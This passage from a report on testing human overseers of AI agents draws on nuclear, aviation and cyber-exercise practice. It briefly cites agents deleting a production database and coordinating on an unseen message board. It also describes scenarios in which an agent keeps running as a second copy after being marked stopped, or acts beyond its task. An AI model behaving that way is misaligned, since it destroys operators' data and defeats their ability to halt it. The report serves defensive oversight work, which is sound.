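The right number of planted tests for AI overseers could be quite different, because reliability depends on how much people in a group differ. Even 100 planted tests give only a rough estimate of one person's hit rate. Someone who catches 80 of them could easily have a true rate anywhere from about 72% to 88%.

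Even a seemingly workable rate of 1% would change how the engineer judges every other request. In the earlier model, she considers a miss 99 times as bad as a needless stop. If planted tests raise the share of failures from one request in 10,000 to one in 100, and she can't tell them from real failures, her best strategy would catch 84% of failures instead of 10%. It would also stop 16% of harmless requests, or about 31 a day, up from almost none. Real people probably adjust less than the model predicts, as the radiologists did, but an organisation should still start with a low rate and watch how many harmless requests people stop.

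An occasional drill makes people more suspicious than usual, which inflates their scores, and the extra suspicion disappears when the drill ends. A permanent programme of planted tests could keep people suspicious of real failures too. Its scores would then describe normal work, as long as the tests continue and people can't recognise them.

Planted tests also need to measure how often people raise false alarms. The system at the European airport couldn't measure this because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. Organisers of AI tests could plant unusual but legitimate requests alongside the dangerous ones and agree on the right answers in advance.

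### What to do after a miss

A single miss says little about whether someone is tired. Suppose that the engineer misses 20% of plants when alert and 60% when tired, and that she is tired a tenth of the time. After one miss, the chance that she is tired is only

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

The probability that the overseer isn't alert rises to 50% after two misses in a row and 75% after three, provided that her condition doesn't change in between. One miss is enough reason to offer her a break, which does little harm if she turns out to be alert. Retraining her requires more evidence, and disciplining her requires far more than most programmes could collect.

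Pooled results are often more useful than individual scores. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study that used planted images to show that screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. A company could use planted tests to find out how long its overseers work before they start to miss more, then shorten shifts to match. If 20 people each see two planted tests a day, the company collects 400 results in ten working days without needing to know who missed what.

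Pooling also weakens the strongest objection to these tests, that they amount to surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that managers could use the data to evaluate performance, and that the tests are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people are rewarded for improving it. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Overseers whose pay depended on catching planted tests would have reason to warn one another about new ones, or to look for signs that an incident is fake rather than signs of danger.

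UC San Diego Health handled this more carefully, assuring employees that their results would not affect their employment. Its staff knew that fake emails would come but not when, and a planted test probably wouldn't work if they knew more. The company in Lain's study also told employees in general terms about its phishing exercises, but it did not ask for their consent to the study or explain it to them afterwards. The company had to cancel one email imitating a chief executive because the email caused too much confusion. A fake order from a research director to keep an agent running could cause similar confusion, so the organisers should tell the director beforehand.

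People will probably learn to spot some plants whatever the organisers do. Organisers can check for this by having outsiders stage a few failures that the regular programme has never used, as airports do with covert testers. If overseers catch 90% of the regular plants and 50% of the outsiders', they have probably learned to recognise the regular plants, or those plants are too easy, and in both cases the lower figure is safer to plan around.

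## Nuclear control room simulators

A planted test usually ends once somebody has noticed the problem or missed it, so it doesn't show whether people can bring a failing system back under control. To test that, organisers need a simulator of the system that can fail without hurting anyone. Nuclear plants in the United States have examined their operators on simulators since the 1980s, and researchers have used similar simulators to compare how crews handle the same accident.

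### Three Mile Island

The practice grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. The accident began when water stopped flowing to the steam generators, which use heat from the reactor to boil a separate supply of water. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve then stuck open and cooling water escaped, but instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, points out that a signal showing the command to close is a poor substitute for one showing the valve's actual position. The operators also had no gauge for the water level in the core. *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that they judged it from the level in another tank, the pressurizer. Because that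 level was high, they assumed that water covered the core. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

With alarms ringing, the operators knew at once that something was wrong, but they misdiagnosed the problem. The accident led to an overhaul of operator training, and a 1987 revision of the rules first required plants to test operators on a simulator, as NRC (1999) recounts.

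### Simulators and licences

The NRC's rules on operators' licences (10 CFR Part 55) call for a "plant-referenced simulator". The definition reproduced by FindLaw describes a simulator that models the systems operators use in one particular plant's control room, including the consoles, and lets them follow that plant's own procedures. Under the NRC rule on fidelity, the simulator must also respond to their actions as the plant would, in normal operation and in accidents. Plants must test its performance, keep the results for four years and correct any discrepancies, as the NRC set out when it amended the rule in 2001. For technical details, they generally follow ANSI/ANS-3.5, an industry standard for training simulators.

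To get a licence, a reactor operator must score at least 80% on a 75-question written exam and pass an operating test, which includes simulator scenarios. Senior operators, who direct the others, answer 25 more questions and need 70% on those as well as 80% overall, according to NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*. Licensed operators must then requalify through an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years.

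The NRC reports that 502 people took the examinations in fiscal year 2016, and that about 95% of reactor operator applicants and 94% of senior operator applicants passed. According to the agency's ten-year review, applicants who fail have been more likely to fail the written part than the operating test since 2007.

A high pass rate mostly shows that plants prepare people well for the test. Plants wrote about 93% of the 2016 examinations, subject to NRC approval, and they have little reason to put forward somebody they expect to fail. The pass rate isn't an estimate of how often a crew would mishandle an accident with misleading instruments, and crews in research studies have done far worse than 95% in simulations of such accidents.

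### One scenario from start to finish

*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2016) describes a scenario that four licensed crews faced on their own plant's training simulator. The crews ran it for a study, so their licences were not at stake, but it has the same elements as an examination.

| Stage | What fails | What the control room shows | What the crew must do |
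|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing. The reactor is at full power | Normal readings | Routine work |
| Two minutes in | All the main pumps supplying the steam generators stop | Falling water levels | Shut down the reactor by hand before it shuts itself down, within about a minute |
| Soon after | Three of four backup pumps fail, and an open valve diverts the water from the fourth | Full flow from the fourth pump | Realise that the water isn't arriving, and start emergency cooling within 45 minutes of the shutdown |
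| Once backup water flows again | A tube breaks in the first steam generator to receive it | Very little, because the incoming water can hide the leak and there is no radiation reading at first | Isolate that generator and keep its pressure low enough that its relief valve stays shut, within about 40 minutes |

The emergency cooling in the third row is called "bleed and feed". The crew opens relief valves to let hot water out of the reactor's cooling system and pumps fresh water in. A crew that waited for the automatic shutdown would have had only 13 minutes to start this cooling, instead of 45. All four crews shut the reactor down by hand and started emergency cooling in time, but three then failed to handle the broken tube as required.

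In a licensing examination, the tasks in the last column that matter most for safety would be *critical tasks*. NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* requires each one to have an objective standard with a clear limit. It gives "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, start the pump" as an example of a bad standard, because an operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still meet it. The examiners have to add a lower limit and agree on it beforehand. A critical task can be very simple. In a comment on a draft of the standards, the Comanche Peak plant in Texas said that after a certain kind of small leak, the one step to verify is stopping the coolant pumps.

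Examiners also record other errors. The standards class an error as significant if, for example, it triggers an automatic safety system when the operator could have avoided doing so. A crew and its members can get different results. An earlier edition of the standards, quoted in the forum post *Here's NUREG 1021, BTW*, allowed a crew to make up for one operator's mistake as long as it completed the critical task. Lesser faults still counted towards the ratings, and the plant used them to decide what to cover in the crew's next training. An operator who fails requalification may have to complete extra training before returning to licensed work.

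### Fourteen crews at Halden

In late 2006, 14 crews of licensed operators took part in the International HRA Empirical Study at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the practice of estimating how likely people are to fail at a task. Each crew faced an easier and a harder version of two simulated accidents, without knowing in advance what would happen.

In one simulated accident, a tube broke inside a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. A harder version added a broken steam pipe and disabled the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) reports that crews took about 10 to 22 minutes on the easier version. One crew failed the 20-minute limit, and another ran over but was excused because it had correctly started with the procedure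 for small leaks. On the harder version, crews took about 20 to 45 minutes, and half missed the 25-minute limit, though all the crews eventually isolated the leak.

Performance on the easier version was a poor predictor of performance on the harder one. The crew that took 45 minutes on the harder version had been in the faster half on the easier one, while the two slowest crews on the easier version both met the limit on the harder one. The correlation between the crews' speed rankings on the two versions is about 0.4, which could be chance with only 14 crews. Each crew ran each version once, so some of the inconsistency is luck. Even so, an organisation that certified its crews on the easier version would have learned little about which crews could handle the harder one.

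Later in the harder version, crews faced a fault much like the one at Three Mile Island. A relief valve kept leaking after the crew had closed it, and the crew had five minutes to shut a second valve behind it. The relief valve's indicator correctly read "open" for seven crews, and all seven shut the second valve in time, the slowest in just under three minutes. The indicator wrongly read "closed" for the other seven, and none of them met the deadline. One was 53 seconds late, three took between 18 and 33 minutes, and three never shut the second valve.

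| Task | Late or failed, clear indications | Late or failed, missing or false indications |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Shut off the leaking relief valve | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The valve result is too clear-cut to be luck, but it reflects the time limit as much as the crews. Bye and colleagues acknowledge that the crews had no obvious reason to suspect the valve during those five minutes, because the pressure looked normal and clearer signs of a leak appeared only later. A test that nobody can pass with the information on the screen doesn't separate good crews from bad ones. Later events are more informative. Two of the three crews that never shut the valve had worked out fairly early that the cooling system was leaking somewhere.

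### The right action for the wrong reason

The second accident cut off all water to the steam generators. The procedures required crews to start emergency cooling when the level in two of the three generators fell below 12%. In the harder version, two of the three gauges stuck just above 12% while the generators emptied, so the gauges never showed that this condition had been met. The researchers could analyse only ten of the crews because of simulator problems. Seven of the ten started emergency cooling too late, between 4 and 24 minutes after the generators had run dry.

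NRC's final report, *The International HRA Empirical Study*, describes each crew's reasoning. Only one of the three successful crews had worked out that the gauges were wrong. The other two had unintentionally raised the pressure in the reactor, which met a different condition for starting emergency cooling. Two of the late crews suspected the gauges but kept working to restore the normal water supply, and in one of these the supervisor disagreed with the operators' suspicions. Three crews read the gauges without looking at how the levels had changed over time. Two had the trends on display but were too busy to study them.

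Pass/fail scoring would have grouped two lucky crews with the one that understood the problem. The researchers could tell them apart because they recorded video and sound, logged every action and interviewed the crews after each run.

Procedures sometimes hindered the crews. Liao and colleagues describe operators who followed instructions word for word, even waiting for conditions to worsen enough to meet a written threshold. They suggest that people under stress do this to reduce how much they have to think.

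These failure rates are higher than a real plant should expect. The researchers deliberately made the harder versions very hard, and the simulator had computer screens instead of the panels the crews were used to. The crews were also short-handed, with three people in the control room and an expert playing everyone else by telephone. During the loss of water, the operator who would usually have watched the levels also had to do an absent colleague's job. On the other hand, the crews expected trouble, as people in a simulator always do.

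Practice may explain some of the difference between tasks. The crews trained on the procedure for a broken tube twice a year, but on a total loss of water only once every six years, normally with working gauges.

### How well analysts predicted the results

Nuclear regulators care about predictions because they can't stage every accident. Thirteen teams of analysts received descriptions of the scenarios, the procedures and the crews' training, and estimated the chance of failure at each task without seeing the results. For the broken-tube accident, their estimates for the same task typically differed by a factor of 30 to 100, even after Liao and colleagues excluded the highest and lowest. For the loss of water, they differed by a factor of about 10, but by then the teams had seen how the crews handled the first accident.

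Many teams of analysts underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest tasks. According to the NRC, analysts often assumed that good procedures would lead most crews through an accident in much the same way, and gave too little weight to the judgements crews have to make. Some teams described the right difficulties but barely changed their estimates to account for them.

All seven crews that missed the first deadline for emergency cooling met the next one, helped by an extra 25 minutes and by gauges that now showed suspiciously flat lines. Many analysts had been too pessimistic about recovery, assuming that a crew that missed the first deadline would probably miss the second.

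The study can't show which team's estimates were most accurate on the easier tasks. Dang, Bye and colleagues explain in *An Empirical Study of HRA Methods* that licensed crews fail too rarely for a few simulator runs to measure their failure rate. For example, all 14 crews stopped the emergency water injection at the right point, but by the formula given earlier for clean drills, the failure rate could still be as high as 19%. The researchers therefore relied more on how crews struggled than on how many failed.

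The later US study used the four crews described above, on the training simulator of the South Texas Project. In another of its scenarios, an electrical panel failed and set off a large number of alarms. The crew then lost the water that cools and seals the reactor's main coolant pumps. They had to stop those pumps within a minute of realising this, and start a backup pump before the seals overheated. All four crews failed. The two faults were unrelated, but the first kept the crews too busy to notice the second. There were no failures in three runs of a scenario with only a broken tube.

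Nine teams of analysts made predictions for this study after visiting the plant, watching a crew train and interviewing its instructors. Their estimates agreed more closely than those in the first study, but still differed by a factor of 10 to 30 for most tasks. They were again too optimistic about the hardest tasks. The NRC thinks the visits may have helped, but some analysts had also taken part in the first study and most knew its results. Teams that used the same method sometimes reached similar numbers for different reasons.

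If specialists with decades of control room data can't predict which simulated accidents a crew will mishandle, an AI company is unlikely to learn from reading its own incident plan which incidents its staff would mishandle.

### What carries over to AI agents

Critical tasks transfer easily to exercises with AI agents. "Stop the agent if it leaves its task" has the same flaw as the pump instruction without a lower limit, because an engineer who stops the agent after it has deleted everything has still complied. A better task would require the engineer to revoke the agent's credentials before it reaches a second cluster, and to confirm within ten minutes, from the list of running programs, that no copy is still active. The organisers should first check that a competent person could meet these limits with the evidence available at each point, since the Halden crews with the false valve reading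 could not meet theirs.

Grading the crew as well as its members is at least as important for AI companies as for nuclear plants. The OpenAI responders who knew about the agents' message board and the leaders who never heard about it might each have passed an individual test. Passing on the evidence isn't always enough either. In one Halden crew, the operators' suspicion was right, but their supervisor disagreed.

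Misleading indications are probably the most valuable thing to copy. When an engineer presses "stop", her screen may show only that the software sent the request, just as the panel at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. An exercise could mark an agent as stopped while a second copy carries on working. If half the teams got that display and half an accurate one, as at Halden, the organisers could tell how much of the failure was due to the display and how much to the people. They could also add a harmless but noisy fault elsewhere to see whether it hides the important one.

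The simulator itself is harder to copy. Engineers know the physics of a reactor, so they can calculate how it should respond to a closed valve and compare the simulator with the plant. Nobody has similar equations for an AI agent. It may act differently each time it runs, and its developer may replace it within months. The tools, permissions and logs around the agent are software, so a company can reproduce them more exactly than a plant can reproduce a control room. Replaying a recorded incident would give every team the same agent, but the recorded agent wouldn't respond when someone intervened. At Halden, by contrast, a crew's early actions changed the accident it faced later.

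The incidents also differ in speed. The Halden crews had minutes to make decisions, whereas the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. A simulator can't train people to step in during a failure that fast, but it can train them to set permissions beforehand and recover afterward. Nuclear practice is a closer match for slower incidents like OpenAI's.

Nuclear crews also have written emergency procedures, regular training and licences they can lose. Most people who oversee agents have none of these, so a poor result has no consequence unless their employer decides on one. Even within the nuclear industry, the NRC has written separate examination guidance for new kinds of plant because the existing methods rest largely on the jobs people do at today's plants. An AI company would likewise have to work out what its overseers do, who may stop a run and what counts as stopped before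 examiners could grade a critical task.

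## Flight and air traffic control simulators

Airlines also train and test their crews in simulators, where pilots practise a standard set of emergencies until the right response is almost automatic. Researchers have used these simulators to find out whether practice on expected failures prepares people for unexpected ones. AI companies need to know this too, because they can only rehearse agent failures that somebody has thought of. Real accidents are too rare to provide enough evidence on this question. According to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, there were 40 fatal accidents per million flights in 1959 and 0.14 per million in a recent five-year period.

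The 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 in New York State, which killed 50 people, is one reason to doubt that practice is enough. The plane was close to stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A pilot should respond by lowering the nose and applying full power, but the captain pulled the nose up and applied only about 75% power. Yet pilots practise this emergency routinely, and the first officer had performed the recovery at least 600 times, according to *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise* (Kinney, 2018).

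### The same emergency with and without warning

In a study published in 2013, the NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams put nine captains and nine first officers in a realistic Boeing 747 simulator and staged three familiar emergencies: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as they do in training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar circumstances, pilots responded more slowly and made more mistakes, and some never recognised what was happening. Geven attributes this to routine drills, in which pilots don't practise recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take.

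Kinney criticises the experiment because the researchers told the pilots that nobody was assessing their skills, which may have made them try less hard. Kinney also objects that each pilot flew with a partner who was in on the study and helped only when asked, whereas real crews solve problems together. The partner's limited help can't easily explain the results, since the same pilots did well with familiar versions, but help probably matters more when a pilot is confused.

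In a 2014 experiment that Kinney describes, Schroeder and colleagues trained pilots to recover from stalls. At first 73% followed the right procedure, and the instructors kept training them until everyone did. The researchers then told the pilots to expect a change of plan at 480 feet, but stalled the plane at 2,100 feet with a strong tailwind. Only 22% followed the procedure. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that fewer than half kept pushing the nose down until the stall warning stopped. However, the pilots never faced this stall with advance notice, so it may have been harder than the ones they had practised.

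In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) made the missing comparison by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once with warning and once without, and varying which came first. Before the surprise stall, they told the pilots that the next part was a study of motion illusions. They then asked each pilot to rate how sick he felt, using a scale beside the throttle, and triggered the stall while he was looking away from his instruments.

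| Step in the recovery procedure | Pilots who did it when warned | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push the nose down before making other large corrections | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Respond promptly to the stall warning and avoid setting it off again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Adjust the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

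The drop was about 1.2 standard deviations for pushing the nose down and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the other steps. Fourteen pilots completed fewer steps when surprised, and none completed more. Their average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though part of the delay came from looking at the sickness scale.

Even so, every pilot recovered without coming near a safety limit, and average height loss rose only from about 1,500 to 1,700 feet. Counting missed steps therefore makes surprise look more dangerous than it was in this simulator. The pilots also had little practice, and Landman and colleagues acknowledge that fuller training might have made them more resistant to surprise.

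The distraction makes the experiment less tidy but more relevant to AI agents, whose overseers usually have other work to do. An exercise that tells an engineer which agent to watch tests her under conditions like those in the middle column.

### Surprise is different from fright

Landman and colleagues distinguish surprise, which occurs when events don't match expectations, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening. The unannounced stall mostly caused surprise. Pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10, compared with 1.4 when they had been warned. Startle ratings differed less, at 4.3 without warning and 1.2 with it, and anxiety did not reliably differ. Heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute whether or not the pilots had been warned.

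Landman and colleagues favour the explanation that people interpret information through a mental picture of the situation. When new information doesn't fit, they have to build another picture before they can choose the right procedure. One pilot said he'd had a different "mental image" of the task and had to switch. Similarly, an engineer who believes an agent is cleaning up old files may mistake a dangerous deletion for part of the cleanup, and teaching her to stay calm wouldn't correct that belief.

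Kinney's own simulator experiments partly support this explanation. Pilots did worse when an engine failure or stall was unexpected, but those with stronger physical signs of stress did no worse than the others. Pilots' eye movements during the unexpected stall suggested that they hadn't recognised the problem. After the unexpected engine failure, their eye movements suggested that their attention had narrowed, so a failure to recognise the problem doesn't fully explain why they did worse.

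Seniority is a poor guide to who will cope with an unexpected event. Kinney describes a study of US Air Force accident reports in which pilots with more flying hours were better at handling malfunctions they had fully practised, but had no such advantage when the emergency included something new. In another experiment, a fire bell and a loud bang just before a landing decision impaired about a third of the pilots, and neither age nor experience predicted which ones. The bell may have confused pilots rather than startled them, since there was no fire. Either way, an organisation can't assume that its most experienced engineers will handle an unfamiliar incident well, so it has to test them on one.

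Surprising people repeatedly is difficult. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* describes an experiment planned with more surprising scenarios than startling ones because the researchers expected to have trouble surprising enough pilots. Overseers who know that every simulator session contains a misbehaving agent will watch for one, so some sessions should contain only normal work.

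### Practising with variety

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO tested whether a different kind of practice would help. They split 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten, at random except that they moved three of the more experienced pilots to keep the groups balanced. All the pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which was unfamiliar to most of them. Each pilot practiced for about half an hour, flying 14 short runs with either an engine failure or a rudder failure.

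The instructor told one group of pilots what would fail and how to respond, and they flew practice runs of the same type one after another. The other group heard only that something would go wrong and got the explanation after the first run of each pair. For this group, the researchers alternated between types of failure and varied the wind, the timing of each failure and the side it affected.

The main test took place at a new airport. One engine gradually lost most of its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Unequal thrust twists the plane, and below about 80 knots the controls can't counter the twist if the good engine is running hard. The pilots therefore had to land faster than usual or use very little power, which neither group had practised.

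| Result | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 56% | 19% |
| Average time to identify an unrelated fault | 136 seconds | 118 seconds |

The difference in landings is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. With ten pilots per group, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 3% to 56% after predictable practice and from 56% to nearly 100% after varied practice. The groups' throttle settings differed by about 1.3 standard deviations, which helps explain the result. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when they lost control, which made the twist worse. The varied group seems to have learned how speed, power and steering affect one another, while the predictable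 group had mostly learned what to do in a particular run.

During practice, the varied group had looked worse because its pilots generally took longer to identify the failures. An instructor who judged the two methods by how quickly people responded in training would have chosen the one that led to more crashes. An AI company could make the same mistake if it rates its exercises by how smoothly they go. It should compare training methods by testing everyone afterwards on a failure that neither group has seen.

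The last row of the table comes from a separate surprise unrelated to the practised skills, in which the airspeed display gradually began to read too low. The varied group was 18 seconds faster on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 15 seconds slower to 51 seconds faster, so varied practice might have helped a little, a lot or not at all. *Startle and Surprise Intervention Training*, a later Delft study, likewise describes the benefit as established only for surprises related to the training.

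The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the pilots benefited from variety, from switching between failures or from having to work out the problem before hearing the answer. An organisation can still adopt all three.

For engineers overseeing agents on a cluster, useful variety would mean applying the same principle in different situations. An agent might kill a colleague's processes in one session, delete shared storage in another, and change someone else's access in a third, all while doing a plausible job. Each time, the engineer would have to notice that the agent was affecting something outside its task. These sessions should alternate with others involving hijacked agents or harmless but odd behaviour, so that stopping the agent is not always the right answer.

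### Training people to cope with any surprise

Nobody can stage every kind of failure, so teaching a general skill for handling surprise would be very useful. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that "if this happens, do that" checklists will become less adequate as automated aircraft acquire more possible states. They also predict that unexpected events will become rarer and more unusual as automation improves. Pilots will then need to solve problems flexibly, an ability they acknowledge is hard to train or measure.

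European regulators have required airlines to include startle and surprise in pilot training since 2018, according to NLR's *Protect your pilots against startle and surprise*. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, did the research behind this requirement with the airline KLM and now offers the training to others. It tried its technique on forty KLM pilots in a session designed to fit an airline's normal training schedule.

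Tests of similar techniques have been disappointing. In one trial during regular airline training, 38 pilots learned to look slowly from the side window across the instruments to their colleague before dealing with a surprise. Only seven used the method in the scenario that followed, and many thought that it didn't suit the situation. *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* reports an experiment with 25 pilots, 13 of whom learned a shorter routine called Aviate, Breathe, Check. The routine made no significant difference to their flying, stress or mental effort. With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only effects larger than about one standard deviation, so the routine may still have a modest benefit.

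So far, the evidence is stronger for varied practice on related failures than for a general routine for staying composed. A routine could still help an overseer of agents if its first step limits the damage. Pausing the agent before investigating gives her time to reassess the situation, whereas a pilot can't pause the plane. The pause has to be quick, safe and acceptable to her colleagues, or she will hesitate to use it.

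### When the automated aid fails

Overseers must also cope when the tools meant to help them fail. Air traffic controllers face this problem with software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close together. Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), used a simulator to examine how such software affected experienced controllers' performance and workload. They noted that automated tools were being introduced before their effects on controllers were well understood.

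An exercise that simulates the failure of an automated aid should include some runs without the aid. If a controller misses a conflict that the software also missed, she may have been relying on the software, or the conflict may have been hard to see. Comparing her with controllers who handle the same traffic unaided would separate the two explanations. An AI company could do the same by staging one agent failure for three groups of engineers: those whose monitor flags it, those whose monitor stays silent, and those who know they have no monitor. If the second group does worse than the third, the lack of an alert is falsely reassuring engineers.

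Experiencing automation failures during training can make operators less complacent. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, 24 people controlled a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended actions. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked significantly more of the relevant information before accepting its advice. Some participants still followed false advice, and they tended to be the ones who checked least. The researchers concluded that this training reduces complacency but may not eliminate it.

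People who experience an aid's failures in training may become more careful only with the part that failed. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 24 people using a system that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that triggered no alarm, while others were only told that failures might occur. Experiencing the missed alarms made people check more for faults when no alarm sounded, and they overlooked fewer of them. It didn't make them check the system's diagnoses more carefully, and they were no less likely to follow a wrong one.

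Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations must formally assign overseers to the role and train them for it. These results suggest that the training should include each kind of failure that matters, not just a warning that an AI can be wrong. An exercise with a silent monitor teaches an engineer to check the agent's log even when there's no alarm. She also needs to practise with a monitor that flags the right command but wrongly explains it as routine maintenance, and with a summary that leaves out the one action she should worry about.

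Training alone is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to overlook problems it doesn't flag. This bias affects teams as well as individuals. Their conclusion is compatible with the experiments, since training can make an error less common without preventing it. It is still a good reason not to rely on one person's judgement of a monitor's advice.

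Staging too many monitor failures could lead engineers to ignore good alarms or to check everything so slowly that they fall behind. Organisers should therefore mix sessions in which the monitor fails with many in which it works, and record how long engineers spend checking.

### How soon to practise again

None of these experiments shows how long the benefit of varied practice lasts. The Dutch pilots took their surprise test in the same session as their practice, and *Looks Fine to Me* also retested its programmers within a single session. A company that trains its overseers once a year therefore has no evidence from this research that they will still be better prepared months later.

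Skills seem to need refreshing. Landman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pilots had difficulty recovering from a stall without a refresher on the procedure. But the pilots in their own experiment had practised stalls earlier in the session and still missed steps when surprised, so recent practice doesn't guarantee a correct recovery. Repeating the same drill more often might keep a procedure fresh without making it easier to recognise when to use it.

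Aviation researchers have tried to base practice intervals on evidence about forgetting. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and Recker, 2014) mentions a 1971 study whose researchers used their findings to give regulators specific guidance on minimum experience requirements. An AI company could gather similar evidence by training all its overseers in the same month, then randomly assigning each to a surprise test after one, three or six months. Each person should take only one test, because taking it is also practice. The test should present a failure that is new to everyone but follows a principle they have learned.

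Whether a company has enough people for this test depends on how quickly the skill fades. If 80% of overseers respond correctly after one month but only 30% do after six months, fewer than 20 people in each group would usually be enough to reveal the drop. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% with the same confidence would take nearly 300 people in each group. Most companies couldn't find that many, so several would have to run the same test and combine their results.

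## Cyber ranges and live red-team exercises

Computer security teams rehearse against human attackers, who conceal what they are doing and change course when the defenders react. A misbehaving AI agent could do the same, unlike a failing reactor or aircraft, so cyber exercises may be the closest existing model for exercises with agents. Some cyber exercises run on a replica network and others on an organisation's real one.

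### Locked Shields

A cyber range is a replica computer network, cut off from real systems, where people can practise attack and defence safely. One of the largest cyber range exercises is Locked Shields, which the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has organised every year since 2010. The 2026 exercise brought together more than 4,000 people from 41 countries, according to NATO CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). Sixteen teams, working from their own countries, each played a rapid reaction force sent to help a fictional ally called Berylia. For two days they defended Berylia's power grids, phone networks, satellite links and election system against about 8,000 attacks. They also had to handle legal questions, public communications, forensic work and government-level decisions.

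Exercises like this usually have a blue team that defends, a red team that attacks, and a white team that referees. At a smaller regional exercise described in DVIDS's *National Guard cyber teams and Adriatic+ partners*, the white team ran the scenario, guided participants, enforced the rules and evaluated the teams. Everyone knows that the exercise is happening, so the white team does not have to keep it secret.

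Preparation for Locked Shields takes longer than the exercise itself. Organisers held a preliminary run with 16 teams in March 2026. In April, participants had nine days of training and familiarisation before the two exercise days, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026*. If an AI company tested its overseers on an unfamiliar replica without such a period, it would partly be measuring how fast they learn a new interface.

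Locked Shields scores are of little use for tracking progress. NATO CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* describes scoring as a way to measure and motivate performance, with better cooperation as the real goal. The organisers redesigned the scoring in 2025 to reward collaboration and resilience (SecurityWeek, 2025), so results from before and after the change aren't comparable. The teams also change. Germany and Singapore formed one of the top three teams in 2025. Both placed in the top three again in 2026 but on different teams, Singapore with Latvia, and Germany with Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland, according to SecurityWeek.

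Locked Shields also provides little evidence about whether people notice rare failures. Even if the organisers divided the 8,000 attacks among the teams, each team would face about 250 a day. The exercise is a good test of how people set priorities and share information when they are overloaded. Testing whether they would spot one intruder in three otherwise quiet months requires an unannounced attack.

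### Live tests of banks

Dutch authorities have overseen live tests of critical financial infrastructure since 2016, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). Their approach grew into TIBER-EU, a framework for "threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming" that the European Central Bank (ECB) publishes. Specialists work out who is likely to attack a firm and how, and testers then imitate those attackers on the firm's real systems.

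The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes such tests compulsory for large financial firms. They must run one on live production systems at least every three years, though the authority can change the frequency, according to the text in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules, which cover systemically important banks, the largest insurers and trading venues, and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test. Firms may use TIBER-EU to meet the requirement.

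| Phase | Typical length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months | The firm appoints a control team, chooses which critical functions to test, assesses the risks and hires the testers |
| Threat intelligence | 4–6 weeks | Outside specialists study likely attackers, and the control team selects at least three scenarios |
| Red team test | 14–15 weeks, at least 12 of them active | Testers write a plan, then try to reach agreed targets and report to the control team every week |
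| Closure | 18 weeks or more | Both sides write reports and replay the events, and the firm plans its repairs |

A full test takes more than a year. At most one scenario may be speculative, and the rest must reflect known threats. AI companies have far fewer past incidents to draw on, so they would probably need a larger share of speculative scenarios.

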